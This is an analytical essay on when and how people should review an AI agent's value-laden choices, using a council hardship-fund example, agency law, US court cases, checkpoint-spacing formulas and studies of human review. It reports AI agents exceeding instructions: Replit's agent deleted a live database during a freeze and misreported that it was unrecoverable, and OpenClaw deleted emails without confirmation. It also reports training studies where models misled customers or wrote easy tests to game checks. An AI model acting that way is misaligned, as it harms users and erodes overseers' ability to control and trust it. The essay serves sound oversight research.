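Sending the letters at once is better than never sending them, since 2.5 is more than zero. Waiting for review is worth more than twice as much, even after subtracting the loss from delay. Without that loss, waiting would be worth 7, so the option value is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, which equals the expected harm that review prevents (0.3 × 15). If the loss from delay exceeds 4.5, the agent should send the letters without waiting.

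This result depends mainly on the council being unable to recall the letters. If it could recall a mistaken batch completely, with a loss of 0.5, sending at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.85, which is better than waiting. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better only if the loss from a mistake is more than about 3.3.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how likely the officer is to endorse the ranking. If that probability were 95%, review would prevent an expected harm of only 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, less than the loss from the delay. Review stops being worthwhile above about 93%. An agent that put the probability at 95% when it was really 70% would send the letters and lose 3.5 in expected value. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the agent whose judgment is under review.

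The example also undervalues review because it leaves out any benefit that follows a refusal. In practice, the officer would probably choose another rule and have the agent produce a new list. If that list were worth 8 after accounting for the extra work, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 8.4.

### Objections to waiting

Delay can itself do irreversible harm. Sunstein notes that if a government puts off an oil project for five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil in those years. The OECD also notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. If the officer is away until Monday and some applicants face eviction on Saturday, the harm from waiting could easily exceed 4.5.

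This objection means that a pause can't be assumed to be safe, but it doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns only the size of one number in the calculation. The council can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting by splitting the decision. If 400 people would get grants under either ranking rule, the agent could write to them immediately and hold back the other 600 grants for the officer. The split is safe only if the officer is choosing between those two rules. If the officer might prefer a lottery, the first 400 letters would already have committed two fifths of the money.

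The calculation assumes that the officer will discover whether the ranking deserves endorsement. If the officer approves every list without reading it, the delay lowers the expected value from 2.5 to 1.5. If the officer instead has a probability d of noticing a ranking they would refuse, and otherwise lets the letters go, waiting is worth 1.5 + 4.5d. This beats sending at once only if d is above about 0.22. A pause can therefore be worth the delay even if the officer misses most bad rankings, but not if the request for approval leaves out the ranking rule.

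Some information arrives only after people act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed instead that the planner would learn about the consequences of development over time whether or not anyone developed the land. The officer can learn whether the council supports the ranking rule by asking colleagues before step 34. But the council may not find out that its letters confuse people until some people have received them. To find out, the agent could send 20 letters first, accepting a small irreversible effect to avoid a larger one.

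A more technical objection concerns decisions that are not all or nothing. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) confirmed that when someone must either commit completely or keep every option open, the prospect of better information favours keeping them open. In his model of a planner who can pave over any share of some farmland, better information also leads the planner to pave less at first.

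But the effect can go the other way when a person divides wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods. Spending is the irreversible choice, because the money is gone. A saver who expects to learn more about investment returns before the next decision has a reason to save more, because the information will be more useful with more money to invest. The saver also has a reason to save less, because better investment decisions will make the future more comfortable anyway. In Epstein's model, the balance depends on α, a measure of aversion to risk. Better information increases saving if α is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and makes no difference if α equals 1.

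A council faces a similar choice if it pays some grants now and keeps the rest of the fund until it has surveyed local need. A good survey would let it do more with each pound it kept. That is a reason to keep more, but also a reason to pay out more now, because the council could then help later applicants adequately with less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility still holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it too finds an exception when people are reluctant to shift benefits between periods.

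Epstein's objection therefore hardly applies to a single pause before all 4,000 letters, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice. It matters more if the agent sends the letters in batches, because the council cannot work out how many to send today from the prospect of a review tomorrow alone.

### Two deletions

A 2025 incident shows what can happen when the only safeguard before an irreversible action is an instruction to ask. In July of that year, Fortune reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief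 executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

Limiting the agent's access to a test copy before the work began could have prevented the deletion. During the work, a software checkpoint, like the action guards that stop an agent before certain types of action, could have shown Lemkin the command before it ran. Lemkin did recover the records when he reviewed the work afterwards, but only because a saved state existed and he did not rely on the agent's account of it.

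In February 2026, TechCrunch reported a similar case involving Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to wait for confirmation before acting. It began deleting emails without waiting. Yue couldn't stop it by sending messages from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The agent had behaved well on a smaller test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction when it did.

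Yue had reviewed the arrangement in advance, but with a test that did not reproduce the problem. If the agent had only had permission to read and label emails, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction. Interrupting the agent saved only the emails it had not yet reached, and a review at the end could have recovered only those the mail service still kept.

The same failure could affect the hardship fund, although neither deletion resulted from a disagreement about values. If the officer tells the agent at the start to ask before sending any letters, the agent has to remember that instruction through more than eight hours of work. The council could avoid depending on the agent's memory by using a mailing system that sends nothing until the officer enters a code.

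## Ratification after the work is finished

Without a checkpoint, the officer may not learn of the agent's choices until after step 40, and must then ratify them or try to reverse them. The term "ratification" comes from the law of agency, which deals with when one person's acts bind another.

### Ratification in the law of agency

Suppose an employee orders a £20,000 van for a firm without permission. The firm is the principal, the employee is the agent and the seller is the third party. If the firm ratifies the order, it owes the seller the price as if it had authorised the purchase from the start. Chapter 4 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law, defines ratification as the affirmance of an earlier act by someone else, which gives the act the same effect as if an agent had done it with actual authority.

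Ratification counts only if the principal knows what it is approving. DeMott, the legal scholar who served as the Restatement's Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and that the consent must identify the conduct it covers. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, likewise requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

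DeMott illustrates the point with a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court held that this did not clearly amount to ratification, because the client had not signed anything stating that accepting the money would approve the settlement.

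Most legal systems also stop a principal from ratifying only the parts it likes. If the firm wants the van, it must take the whole contract, along with responsibility for any false statements the employee made to get it. Otherwise the firm could hold the seller to terms the seller never agreed to.

Ratification has time limits because a principal who can wait has something like a free option. If the market price of the van rises to £23,000, the firm can ratify and gain £3,000, but if it falls to £17,000, the firm can refuse and buy elsewhere, leaving the seller with the loss. Under the Restatement, a principal therefore can't ratify once circumstances have changed so much that ratification would be unfair to the third party. In the US, but not in England, the seller can also withdraw before the firm ratifies. In Germany, the seller can demand an answer, and if the firm doesn't give one within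 two weeks, that counts as a refusal.

### Where the comparison with AI agents holds and fails

The knowledge requirement also suits AI agents. An officer who signs off a report that reads "1,000 grants awarded, all payments made" has not ratified the ranking rule, because nothing in the report showed that there was a choice. The agent has to disclose the choice. Human agents have a similar legal burden when a principal is asked to consent to conduct that would otherwise breach their duty of loyalty. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that the principal can consent only if the agent discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would affect the principal's judgment.

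A principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not release the agent from liability. In an example that DeMott takes from the Restatement, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. The agent remains liable because the principal was limiting the damage and had not forgiven the loan. An officer who lets the grants stand because recovering them would hurt 600 families is in a similar position. The council should record that it accepted the payments without endorsing the ranking. Otherwise, whoever runs the fund next year may treat the acceptance as a precedent.

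The comparison is weaker in other respects. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, which does not describe a council and its software. This matters because a human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the people harmed. An AI agent has no money, so if the council disowns its choice, either the council or the applicants will bear the loss.

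In law, ratification also supplies authority that the agent lacked when it acted. If the council told the agent to settle open questions as it thought best, the agent already had that authority, and the officer's later approval is only an endorsement.

The rule against ratifying only the favourable parts also needs adapting. Before step 34, the officer can keep the agent's record of everyone's income and discard the ranking without being unfair to anyone. After the letters have gone out, cancelling 600 grants and keeping the other 400 is much closer to what the law forbids. The applicants are also in a worse position than the van's seller, who could withdraw and find another buyer.

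### The case for judging finished work

Late review has advantages. The officer can judge an actual list of 1,000 households instead of a plan for one, and does not have to imagine how a phrase such as "severe need" will apply to 4,000 forms. The agent interrupts the officer only once in ten hours. If something is wrong and the agent can undo it, the officer loses little by waiting.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "post-facto validation" in *GoEX* for reviewing an agent's actions after they have run. They wanted this to replace having a person read and approve the code or command a model proposes before it runs. They argue that people often find it much easier to judge what an action did than to work out from the code what it will do. Because the action has already happened when the person reviews it, they add an undo function and "damage confinement", which limits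 what the agent can reach. For example, a user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account.

The GoEX software can undo an agent's actions in several ways. For an action on an outside service, such as sending a Slack message, it first looks for a matching reverse action in a table. If the table has none, a language model proposes one. The software records whether the proposal worked, so the model should be wrong about each type of action at most once. Developers who need a guarantee that actions can be undone can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

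For databases, the user can choose between two methods. In one, the model writes a command to reverse the change, and the software tests it on a small mock-up. In the other, the database holds the change open until the user commits or cancels it. The second method gives stronger guarantees but slows the database down. It also makes "after" ambiguous again, because the user reviews the result after the agent has done the work but before the change becomes permanent. An officer who reviewed the completed list at the end of step 33 would be doing much the same.

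Patil and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approach. Emails cannot be unsent after a while, so for email the software can only restrict access. They also warn that when feedback arrives late, further work may already depend on a mistake. They say their preference for checking results is partly philosophical. They write that it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

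The grant list is more like the audit report. A thousand names chosen by severity of need look much like a thousand chosen by expected benefit, and the officer can tell which rule the agent used only by finding out how it made the list. "Validation" is also slightly misleading here, because it suggests a correct result to check against, and no test comparable to a software test could show that need should come before benefit. Developers often have a correct result to check against, or think they do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers who struggle to review an agent's code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct.

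Judging by what their developers publish, agents have since become much easier to watch than to correct. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks) and counted how many clearly showed each part of the system around an agent.

| What the document clearly shows | Documents out of 63 |
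|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring what it does | 37 |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 |
| Independent validation of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 |

Post-facto validation depends on being able to undo what the agent did, but only two of the documents Shi and DiFranzo chose clearly showed how recovery works. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have recovery tools that they do not describe in public. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They also note that a complete log is of little use to someone who cannot challenge what it records.

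### When refusal costs more than it gains

Even an officer who has all the facts may have little reason to refuse by the end. The cost of refusal is what the reviewer must give up, in work, time and harm to others, by rejecting a choice the agent has already made. A sensible reviewer refuses only when the gain from a better choice exceeds that cost:

Refuse if G > R

G is the gain from the better choice and R is the loss from refusal. Suppose the officer thinks ranking by expected benefit would be an improvement worth 20 steps of the agent's work. If all the work since step 3 depends on the ranking rule, the officer decides as follows.

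| When the officer reviews | Gain from changing the rule | Cost of refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of step 5 | 20 steps | 2 steps | Refuse |
| End of step 20 | 20 steps | 17 steps | Refuse |
| End of step 40 | 20 steps | 37 steps | Accept |

The officer has the same opinion of the rule in every row. Refusing at the end of step n loses n − 3 steps of work. The officer would therefore refuse up to the end of step 22 and accept from the end of step 23, when the loss reaches 20 steps and the gain from refusing no longer exceeds it.

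This makes a record of approvals hard to interpret. An officer might review 40 funds and prefer a different rule in every one, with the gain from the preferred rule worth 1 step in the first fund, 2 in the second, and so on up to 40. The officer refuses 38 times when reviewing at step 5, 23 times at step 20, and only three times at step 40. Someone who saw only the step 40 figures might conclude that the agent's values matched the officer's in 37 of the 40 funds, when they matched in none. Late review can still catch a very bad choice, but a review at step 40 is certain to end in approval if the gain is 37 steps or less.

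R includes only what redoing the ranking would take from now on, so this argument does not depend on the officer committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. Past and future work are easy to confuse here because the agent would be repeating work it has already done. If the agent could produce a new ranking in ten minutes, R would be close to zero and the officer should refuse, however many hours the first list took.

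A better objection is that agent time is cheap. If the agent cost £10 an hour, redoing 37 steps would take nine and a quarter hours and cost the council £92.50, and a gain equal to 20 steps of work would be worth only £50. The choice of rule could redirect 600 grants, or £1.2 million, so an officer who cares at all which rule is used should value the better one at far more than £50 and order the work done again. Computing costs alone would therefore rarely make late review a formality.

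The argument is much stronger once refusing would harm other people. Refusing after step 33 means another night of computing and perhaps a day's delay. After step 34, it also means telling 600 households that their good news was a mistake, and compensation would not undo most of that harm. An officer could value the better rule at several hundred thousand pounds and still reasonably decide to let the letters stand.

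### What two US courts made of late review

US judges have had to decide how much an official review is worth when it comes after an agency has committed to a decision. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Agencies may still choose a harmful option once they have considered its effects, so the timing of the study matters a great deal.

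*Metcalf v. Daley*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2000, concerned a plan by the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, to resume hunting grey whales after a break of about seventy years. In 1995 the Makah asked the US government to help them get an international quota. The responsible agency, NOAA, signed a contract in March 1996 promising to propose one, but began an environmental assessment only after opponents complained in June 1997. It signed a second contract on 13 October and published the final assessment, which found no significant impact, on 17 October. An international meeting approved a quota the next day.

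Two of the three judges held that the assessment came too late. They placed the "point of commitment" at the first contract, since an unfavourable finding after that would have put NOAA in breach. The assessment was meant to inform the decision, but by then it included the harm that refusing could do, warning that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably plunge the tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States.

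Judge Kleinfeld dissented. The contract did not allow anyone to kill a whale, because the international body still had to approve a quota and the agency still had to issue regulations. Nobody had identified an error in the assessment. Kleinfeld wrote that the officials naturally wanted a particular answer, but that a court should read the document and check whether it distorts the facts. Punishing officials for having a preference would only teach them to keep it out of the written record. His position is close to Patil and colleagues' view that reviewers should judge the output, while the majority thought the process had tainted it.

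The majority ordered a new assessment but worried that the agency might already have decided its outcome. NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology* records what happened next. The new assessment, completed in July 2001, again favoured a hunt. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency should have prepared a full environmental impact statement and that the tribe needed a waiver under a separate law on marine mammals. The agency granted the waiver in June 2024. One would expect the second assessment to agree with the first whether the early contract had biased the officials or the first assessment had been right, so these later decisions do not settle the disagreement between the judges.

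The First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) concerned a plan to build a cargo port on Sears Island, an undeveloped island in Maine. The Sierra Club argued that the official study had overstated the need for six berths and neglected a smaller port on the mainland. The study had also estimated that the port would require clearing 50 acres of wild land, but the actual figure was 124. The group asked for work to stop while the court considered these claims. The trial judge refused, partly because the state could remove the causeway to the island later.

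The appeals court sent the case back. Judge Breyer wrote that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than a barely started one. Suppliers, workers, local officials and new residents become attached to it and press for it to continue. Removing it would also mean destroying and reseeding the clam beds a second time. Under this law, a court can normally only tell an agency to read a proper study and decide again, which is more likely to be "an exercise in futility" the further the project has gone.

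Breyer contrasted this with a law that protects land native Alaskans use for hunting and fishing by limiting how much harm an agency may choose to do. A late review under that law can force a change, because the agency has to meet a standard as well as reconsider. Similarly, if the council had already decided that households facing eviction come first, a late reviewer who found that the list broke this rule would have to correct it. If the council only asked an officer to look over the ranking again, the officer could leave it unchanged.

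The port's later history complicates the argument. In May 1989 the trial court ordered work to stop, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a summary in a law reporter. In 1996 Maine's governor abandoned the port, even though the causeway and access road already existed. The Bangor Daily News (2024) attributes this to numerous lawsuits and a cost that had grown to $70 million. The project could still be stopped after work had begun, and most of the spending still lay ahead. But stopping it took determined opponents with lawyers, and unsuccessful applicants to a hardship fund are unlikely to have that kind of support.

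Both courts assumed that commitment influences later judgment, but neither measured the effect. In 2025, the Supreme Court held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that the ruling recognised that a court need not always suspend an approval while an agency repairs a defective review. More projects can therefore continue during the review, which was what worried Breyer.

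### Whether later approval justifies an earlier act

Suppose the officer reads everything after step 40 and sincerely approves. That approval may seem to make the agent's decision at step 3 acceptable. Philosophers have debated this idea in work on paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. Rosemary Carter went further in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), arguing that a person's consent can justify interference even when it is given afterwards. If someone drags a stranger away from a bridge that is about to collapse, and the stranger is grateful on learning why, it would be odd to say the rescuer still owes an apology.

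An act may produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. Someone brainwashed by their captors may sincerely thank them, but that doesn't excuse the brainwashing. Any account like Carter's therefore has to exclude approval that the interference itself produced.

Milder versions of this are harder to rule out. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously form to fit what is available to them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. An officer who can no longer change the ranking, and has spent a week defending it on the phone, might similarly come to feel quite sincerely that the fund was always meant to prioritize severity of need.

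But people also change their minds because they learn something. The officer may have preferred expected benefit until meeting some of the people with no income. Elster suggests that a preference formed by adapting to the available options tends to reverse when the other options return, while one formed through experience tends to last. To find out which happened, the council could ask the officer which rule to use for next year's fund, when either is available again. If the officer goes back to expected benefit, this year's approval was probably an adaptation to what had already happened.

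Carter's argument transfers badly to the hardship fund for another reason. In cases of paternalism, the person who consents is the one who was interfered with. Here the officer would be consenting to something the agent did to 4,000 applicants. Asking the applicants instead would not solve the problem, because those who received grants have an obvious reason to approve of the rule that selected them.

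Later consent also cannot guide the agent's choice, because at step 3 the agent does not know whether the officer will approve. If approval afterwards justifies the choice, an agent that expects approval has a reason to go ahead without asking, especially if the officer becomes more likely to approve as the consequences of refusing get worse.

### Judging a choice by how it turned out

A reviewer who waits long enough will also see the consequences of a choice, and these can distort judgment even when the reviewer has no stake in it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments on this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. Eight per cent of patients died from the operation, and the physician decided to go ahead. Participants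 who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision more highly than those who read that the man had died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

Participants had all the relevant information the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the outcome. The participants Baron and Hershey asked thought that outcomes should not count, but outcomes influenced their judgments anyway. A replication with 692 participants, published in 2023, found a larger effect than the original.

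An officer might react in the same way to a newspaper story. The same ranking will look foolish if a family that received a grant loses its flat anyway, and wise if the family keeps it. But outcomes deserve some weight here, for two reasons that did not apply in the experiments. The officer may not know everything the agent knew, so a bad result can be a sign that the agent overlooked something. The results of a thousand grants are also much stronger evidence than the result of one operation. If each grant independently has a 30% chance of preventing an eviction, the fund should prevent about 300, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 30. A total of 200 would be strong evidence that the agent's estimates were wrong.

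The number of evictions prevented measures benefit, so anyone who judges the fund by it has already taken a side on the question from step 3. That number would therefore not be evidence against ranking by severity of need.

### Feedback before and after outcomes in AI training

Two studies from January 2025 tested the timing of human judgment in a different setting, the training of AI models, and their conclusions at first seem opposite.

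Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer straight after reading it, so the rating depends partly on how they expect things to turn out, and the model can influence those expectations. For example, a model acting as a shop assistant might say that a television has a feature it lacks, and the customer will be pleased with the answer until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues showed evaluators a simulated consequence, such as the customer discovering the missing feature, before asking for the rating. Models trained on these later ratings were more truthful and more useful to customers than models trained on immediate ones.

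In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found an advantage in approving a model's steps before the outcome is known. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for whatever good results follow it, so a model can learn a plan that gets a high score in a way its overseers don't understand. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that a faulty program could pass. Under their method, an overseer rewarded each step according to how good it looked at the time, including how useful the overseer expected it to be later. The model got no extra reward for the first step if the program later passed the tests, so it had no incentive to make them easy.

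The results are compatible because the models manipulated different things. The shop assistant could distort the customer's forecast, and the actual consequence exposed the distortion. The programming model wrote the tests that measured its own success, so it could distort the outcome, which made the overseer's earlier judgment more reliable. Each method would be vulnerable in the other's setting, because a model can persuade an overseer to approve a bad step in advance or arrange the results that a later evaluator sees.

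Neither study is much of a guide to when a council officer should review a grant scheme. Both measured how feedback changes what a model learns over many training examples, whereas the officer has to decide whether to accept one finished piece of work. In both, the researchers could also check the model against a known standard, such as whether the television had the feature or the program worked. And an officer who rejects the ranking after step 40 has to deal with 600 households that have already been paid, a problem that an evaluator giving a low rating in training doesn't have.

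## What review costs in time and attention

If the officer reviews the ranking rule at the end of step 3, the council never has to disappoint 600 households. But earlier and more frequent review takes time the officer could spend on other work, and the agent may have to wait for an answer. An officer who has already dealt with many requests may also check the next one less carefully.

The agent's waiting time and the officer's attention do not always rise together. If a review takes 15 minutes and the officer is free when the agent stops, the agent also waits 15 minutes. If the agent stops at six in the evening and the officer starts work at nine the next morning, the agent waits more than 15 hours for the same 15 minutes of attention. An officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds saves nearly all of those 15 minutes but has not really reviewed anything.

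An agent's work may also take more reviewing than a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 conversations about proposed code, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code.

### How far apart reviews should be

A short calculation can balance the time spent on reviews against the work that the agent has to redo. Call a choice unwanted if the officer would reject it on seeing it. Let C be the length of a review in minutes, T the minutes of agent work between reviews, and M the average minutes of work between unwanted choices. Reviewing takes C/T minutes for every minute of work. An unwanted choice comes, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the agent has to redo T/2 minutes of work. This happens once every M minutes, which adds T/(2M):

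Cost per minute of work = C/T + T/(2M)

Longer gaps reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when a small change in T saves as much on one term as it adds to the other, which happens when C/T² = 1/(2M). Solving for T gives:

T = √(2CM)

If a review takes 15 minutes and an unwanted choice comes up every eight hours (480 minutes), then T = √(2 × 15 × 480) = √14,400 = 120 minutes. In the hardship fund, the officer would review the work after steps 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40.

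| Time between reviews | Minutes spent reviewing, per hour of work | Minutes of work redone, per hour of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 0.9 | 60.9 |
| 60 minutes | 15 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 120 minutes | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 240 minutes | 3.75 | 15 | 18.75 |

Reviewing every step would double the length of the task. But the interval between reviews, T, doesn't have to be exact. An officer who reviews twice or half as often as is best loses only a quarter more time than at the best interval. A rough guess at M is therefore good enough, since a guess four times too high only doubles T.

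The rule comes from computing. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) calculates how often a computer should save its work in case a job fails. On one installation Young knew, saving took 15 seconds and failures came about 15 hours apart, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. In the hardship fund, saving a copy of the files takes almost no time, so C is instead the time a person needs to look at them.

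### What the spacing rule assumes

Young assumed that saving takes little time compared with the gap between failures, that failures occur at random, and that someone notices each one immediately. A 15-minute review is short enough compared with 480 minutes to meet the first assumption. The second is weaker, since Young admitted that real failures tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

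The timing of value-laden choices can be even less random. In the hardship fund example, the main ones come at steps 3, 14 and 27. Suppose the officer rejects all three of the agent's answers, and the agent has to redo everything it did after each one. With reviews at the ends of steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, the officer spends an hour reviewing and the agent repeats 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 steps, or three hours of work. With reviews straight after steps 3, 14 and 27, the officer spends 45 minutes and the agent repeats no later steps. A regular schedule is useful mainly for choices whose timing nobody could have predicted.

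Nobody notices an unwanted value choice immediately, because an unwanted ranking rule doesn't make a program crash. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied a similar problem in supercomputers, where data can be corrupted silently. They showed that Young's interval still works if the system keeps its older saved states and can tell which was the last sound one. The delay in noticing then adds the same amount of lost time to every error, however far apart the saves are. But Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, found that when errors take very long to detect, the interval should be at least as long as that delay. If the officer cannot judge a policy on incomplete forms until the agent has counted them, checking every half hour before then wastes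 time.

The rule also assumes that the agent redoes only the work that came after the unwanted choice. If it has to redo the whole interval, the overhead becomes C/T + T/M and the best interval falls to √(CM), or about 85 minutes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result for AI agents and tests it with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. For each of three levels of checking overhead, the predicted interval had the lowest total overhead of those measured. The checker was a program that could work out the right answer, which is possible for arithmetic but not for the choice between need and benefit.

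C is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how review time is counted. If a minute of the officer's time is worth three times a minute of the agent's, each review counts as 15 minutes of waiting plus 45 for the officer's time. C is then 60, and the best interval is 240 minutes. On the other hand, the officer spends part of each review reading what the agent has done since the last one, and has to read all of it however often the reviews happen. Only the fixed part of the review, such as recalling the details of the fund, affects the best interval. If that part takes 10 of the 15 minutes, the best interval falls from 120 minutes to about 98.

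Finally, the formula counts only work that the agent can redo, so it leaves out harm to people who have already received a letter.

### Placing reviews where errors are likely

A fixed interval makes most sense when every step is equally risky. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model that can space reviews unevenly. They began by watching eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people first checked whether the result was right. If it was not, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that step onwards.

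The model calculates how long this sequence will take on average. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Time[i, j] is the expected time from there to the end of the task, and Best[i] is the lowest value of Time[i, j] for any j:

Time[i, j] = confirm + P(no error) × Best[j] + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + Best[m − 1])

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. If there is no error, the user continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects the steps up to m and corrects the error, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The agent could get those steps wrong again, so the user can be sure only of the work up to step m − 1 and plans the next check from there. After a successful check on the final step, the remaining time is zero. A computer can therefore start at the end of the task and work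 backwards, finding the best next check from each position.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task, whose steps the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time for correction, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks come. Solving the recursion gives the following expected times, assuming all later checks are in the best places.

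| First check | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After step 1 | 7.7 |
| After step 2 | 7.5 |
| After step 3 | 7.9 |
| After step 4 | 8.4 |
| After step 5 | 8.9 |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and then after step 5. The first two steps are the least reliable, and the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The other three have a 65% chance of all being right, which is high enough that another check among them would take more time than it saved.

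### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people. In a web application, participants viewed screenshots of a simulated agent filling a shopping cart, editing an image or playing a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted errors that they had seen real agents make. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end.

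The extra checks reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants (39 of 48) preferred them. Participants finished about 29% sooner when the error came early and 2% sooner when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to think about.

Each participant completed seven trials, six of which contained an error. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, an agent would finish about a third of these tasks without an error, and in those cases extra checks only take up time. Participants also sat in front of the screen for the whole session, which lasted about 15 minutes. If an agent calls an officer away from other work four times in ten hours, the officer has to recall the case each time, and the experiment did not measure that.

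### Why the model suits value choices poorly

The model assumes that results are clearly either correct or incorrect, but the preliminary study with eight people had shown how that assumption can fail. The agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more than necessary but had better transport links. Zhou and colleagues considered this choice arguably worse but not objectively wrong, and participants had trouble diagnosing it. The ranking rule presents the same difficulty. An officer who checks the steps for the first mistake may pass step 3 because the agent applied its rule perfectly.

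The recursion would still work if "correct" meant "acceptable to this officer", and it would favour a check soon after step 3 if the officer was quite likely to reject the agent's rule. But the council would need to estimate that likelihood. Developers can use records of an agent's past performance to estimate how often it clicks the wrong button, whereas two officers may have quite different chances of rejecting the same rule.

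Better agents would make this problem worse. In a simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that it was best to check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only once, at the end, when it got 99% right. An agent that never misreads a payslip could still rank by severity when the officer wants to rank by benefit. If the council used only the agent's factual accuracy in the model, it would drop the checks that might reveal the ranking rule.

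In the model, everything before a confirmed step also counts as correct. If an officer approved the work at step 20 without learning about the ranking rule, any later search for errors would therefore exclude that rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is not the only consideration, and suggest that future versions could require checks for high-stakes actions.

### Several agents and one reviewer

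So far the officer has been free whenever the agent stopped. If several agents share one reviewer, each may also have to wait for the reviewer to deal with the others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to calculate the average wait before a review begins:

Wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average length of a review, and c² measures how much the length varies. c² is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 for the random variation that simple queueing models assume.

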